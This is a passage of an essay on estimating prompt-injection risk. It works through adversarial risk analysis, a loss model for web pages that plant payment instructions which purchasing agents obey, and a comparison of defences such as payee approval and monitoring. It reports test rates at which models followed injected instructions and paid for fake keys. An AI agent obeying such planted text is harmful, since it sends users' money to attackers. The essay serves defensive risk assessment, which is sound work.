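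Warnings of a prompt-injection disaster, such as those from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, are also hard to score, because they give no date and could still come true after years in which nothing happens. The attack on Cline was serious, but it hardly amounts to the wave of breaches that David C feared.

If such warnings include probabilities, we can calculate how strongly the years without a disaster count against them. Someone who gave a disaster a 60% chance in each of four years implied only a 2.6% chance that all four would pass without one, and should now lower the estimate considerably. Four years without a disaster would be unsurprising to someone who said 20% a year, since the chance of that was 41%.

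In April 2026, Google said it expected prompt injection on the web to grow. This is probably correct, but it would have been a safe prediction for almost any new kind of attack. A defender would learn more from a forecast that, by a given date, at least 1,000 websites will contain instructions for agents to make payments, or that a named agent will cost its customers more than $1 million.

Halstead and Righetti's survey also asked when AI would reach the level of exploit-writing in their scenario, a forecast that was easier to check. The median expert answered 2031 and the median superforecaster 2029. The survey ended in January 2026, and later that year Anthropic's Claude Mythos was much better at developing exploits than earlier models. Halstead and Righetti did not consider their exact condition met, because no version without strong safeguards was publicly available when they wrote, but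 they thought both dates already looked too late.

Forecasts of harm have sometimes erred the other way. Many people expected the PHP flaws of October 2026 to lead to mass break-ins within days, but none had been reported by the end of the month. A few cases can't establish a general bias, but they are a reason to forecast an attacker's ability and the resulting damage separately.

### Attackers who respond to defences

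SaferAI compares its models to the risk assessments that the nuclear industry began using in 1975. According to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's post about the project, the first such study drew heavy criticism but correctly identified seemingly minor faults as a major source of danger. The Three Mile Island accident four years later began with such faults. The analogy is limited because attackers, unlike reactor parts, can study a system's defences and choose where to attack.

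Researchers on terrorism have objected for years to assigning probabilities to attackers' choices much as an engineer assigns them to equipment failures. The US Department of Homeland Security used this approach to assess the risk of bioterrorism. A committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the department's method in 2008 and wanted models that treated terrorists as intelligent opponents who observe defences and pursue their own goals.

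Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argued that even perfectly calibrated experts can give a misleading answer, because their probabilities reflect what the defender knows, while the attacker acts on different information. Suppose experts give a company's AI assistant a 5% chance of having an exploitable flaw. An attacker who has bought and tested the same assistant knows whether the flaw exists, and will attack if it does. The 5% may fairly reflect the experts' knowledge, but it poorly describes how the attacker will choose among 20 such companies, because the attacker will choose the vulnerable one.

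A reader of SaferAI's post raised a similar problem. If an attack became very profitable, the number of attempts could rise sharply, and if losses grew, defenders would spend more on preventing attacks. Multiplying separately estimated factors leaves out both effects, so the reader suggested asking experts directly about total damage. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that a single total would not show where the risk comes from. It conceded that its models treat the factors as independent, and that their biggest drawback is probably that they are static. It hopes to use both kinds of question and compare the results, as Halstead and Righetti did.

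Adversarial risk analysis, which Ríos Insua, Ríos and Banks set out in 2009, draws on game theory. The defender models the attacker's decision instead of assigning it a fixed probability. Because the defender doesn't know exactly what the attacker wants or believes, a computer simulates many possible attackers and works out what each would do against each defence.

Suppose criminal groups can attack a company's AI agent through web pages or email. The company thinks that web attacks would earn each group between $20,000 and $60,000, and email attacks between $30,000 and $50,000, with every value in each range equally likely. Each group could instead earn $25,000 from an unrelated scam, and chooses whichever option pays most. At first every group attacks the agent, half through the web and half by email.

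The company then considers a filter that halves the earnings from web attacks. In the simulation, web attacks would then earn at most $30,000, so every group would switch to email and the number of attackers would not fall. An analyst who kept the attack probabilities fixed would miss this switch and expect the filter to reduce the company's problem on the web and leave email unchanged. If a filter halved the earnings from both routes, only a quarter of the groups could still earn more than $25,000, so the other three-quarters would leave for the unrelated scam.

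The simulated attackers are still based on somebody's guesses about money and motives, which can be badly wrong. The defender also has to decide how far the attacker anticipates the defence, and whether the attacker expects the defender to anticipate that. The full calculation would be excessive for many companies, but before buying a defence they can still ask where an attacker would go next.

### A worked estimate: agents that pay the wrong person

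Consider the chance that, within 12 months, text planted on web pages makes purchasing agents send unauthorised payments to one attacker, with total losses above $10 million. The loss to the most successful attacker of the year is

loss = agent visits × attacker's share of visits × compliance rate × share of payments kept × average payment

The visits are page visits by agents that can make payments. If ten million users each gave an agent one shopping task a week, and each task involved 20 pages, the agents would make about 10 billion visits a year. The share of payments kept is the proportion that get past spending limits, human approval and the bank's fraud checks and are not refunded.

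| Factor | Low | Middle | High | Evidence | Loss if only this factor changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent visits in a year | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion | Guessed | $90 to $9,000 |
| Attacker's share of visits | 0.01 per million | 1 per million | 100 per million | Low value from web scans, others guessed | $9 to $90,000 |
| Compliance rate | 0.6% | 3% | 15% | Low and high values measured in tests | $180 to $4,500 |
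| Share of payments kept | 2% | 10% | 50% | Guessed | $180 to $4,500 |
| Average payment | $3 | $30 | $300 | Low value from a real campaign, others guessed | $90 to $9,000 |

Even the measured values come from slightly different situations. The low share is roughly how often the 2025 web scan found pages meant to steal data, which is only a proxy for pages meant to steal money. The 0.6% compliance rate is for closed-source models summarising pages, and the 15% is the proportion of models that paid $3 for a fake licence key in Zscaler's tests. A well-protected agent could comply less than 0.6% of the time.

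Multiplying the middle values gives 10,000 visits to the attacker's pages, 300 payments, 30 payments kept and a loss of $900. The low values give a loss of less than one cent, and the high values give $225 million. This range is far too wide to use directly, because reaching either end would require all five factors to be extreme at once. If each factor independently had a 5% chance of exceeding its high value, the chance of all five doing so would be about three in ten million.

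A better method treats each low and high value as the ends of a 90% range and measures the range in powers of ten. The attacker's share spans four powers of ten, visits and payment size span two each, and the remaining factors span 1.4 each. For independent factors on this scale, with bell-shaped uncertainty, the combined width is the square root of the sum of the squares:

√(2² + 4² + 1.4² + 1.4² + 2²) ≈ 5.3 powers of ten

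This gives a 90% chance that the loss is between about $2 and $400,000, and a 0.6% chance that it exceeds $10 million. The attacker's share of visits contributes 16 of the 28 units under the square root, or 57% of the uncertainty. Better laboratory tests of compliance could remove at most 7% of it. Most research on prompt injection therefore measures a factor that matters fairly little to this estimate.

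The factors are probably not independent. An attacker whose scheme works will buy more advertising, push more pages up the search rankings and ask for larger sums. If the attacker's share and the average payment rise and fall together, their widths are added before squaring, for a total of six powers of ten. The chance of a loss above $10 million then grows to 2.2%, nearly four times the chance with independent factors, even though the values in the table are unchanged.

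A new attack method could also make the table irrelevant. Suppose there is a 5% chance that someone finds a highly reliable attack on a popular agent, and that losses would then have a 30% chance of exceeding $10 million. The total chance of losses that large becomes 0.95 × 2.2% + 0.05 × 30%, or about 3.6%. Both the 5% and the 30% are guesses. A forecaster could reasonably report a chance of 0.6% to 3.6% and say that most of the difference comes from assumptions about how attackers behave.

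At the middle values, the attacker earns only nine cents per visit, so stealing $10 million would take about 110 million visits, or more than 1% of all visits in the estimate. That would be hard to do unnoticed. If controls were looser, so that agents typically made payments of $300 and half of those payments went through and were never reversed, the attacker would earn $4.50 per visit. The chance of a $10 million loss would then rise from 2.2% to about 12%, even before allowing for a new method. Companies that sell purchasing agents can set these controls, so they can do more to change the likelihood of this attack than to estimate it.

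### Deciding what to spend

A defender with a range of probabilities only needs to check whether the decision changes within that range. Suppose one company's agent makes nearly all of these purchases, and the attack would cost the company $20 million in refunds and lost business. The company is considering three defences, whose costs and effects are invented for this example. The break-even chance for each defence is again its yearly cost divided by the loss it would prevent.

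| Defence | Yearly cost | Share of loss prevented | Break-even chance on its own | Break-even chance once approval is in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer approves each new payee | $50,000 | 90% | 0.3% | – |
| Team that monitors payments | $400,000 | 60% | 3.3% | 33% |
| Agent buys only from vetted sellers | $2 million | 99% | 10% | Never worth it |

Customer approval is worth buying at any chance of attack from 0.6% to 3.6%, so the company can buy it without settling the argument about the attacker's share of visits. Approval also leaves the other defences only $2 million of losses to prevent, down from $20 million. Monitoring would then save at most $1.2 million and would pay for itself only if the chance of attack were above 33%. A company that compared each defence with the full $20 million might buy both and waste most of the money spent on monitoring.

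Approval also works better against attackers who adapt. A filter for suspicious web pages does nothing about the same instruction in an email, but a customer who has to approve an unfamiliar payee may stop the payment however the instruction arrived. The 90% could still be too high, because people who approve many purchases get careless and an attacker can choose a payee name that looks familiar. The company can test this with fake payees. Even if approval prevented only half of the loss, its break-even chance would be 0.5%, just below the bottom of the range.

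The range matters more if the company can't use approval, perhaps because customers want an agent that never interrupts them. Suppose it thinks the chance of the attack is equally likely to be 0.6% or 6%. At the average of 3.3%, monitoring would save $396,000 but cost $400,000, so the company would narrowly decide against it. If the company could find out which value was right, it would buy monitoring only in the 6% case, for a net gain of $320,000. That case has a 50% chance, so the information is worth up to $160,000. The company could spend some of that on searching its own agents' logs for visits to pages with planted payment instructions, which would help narrow the estimate of the factor that contributes most of the uncertainty.
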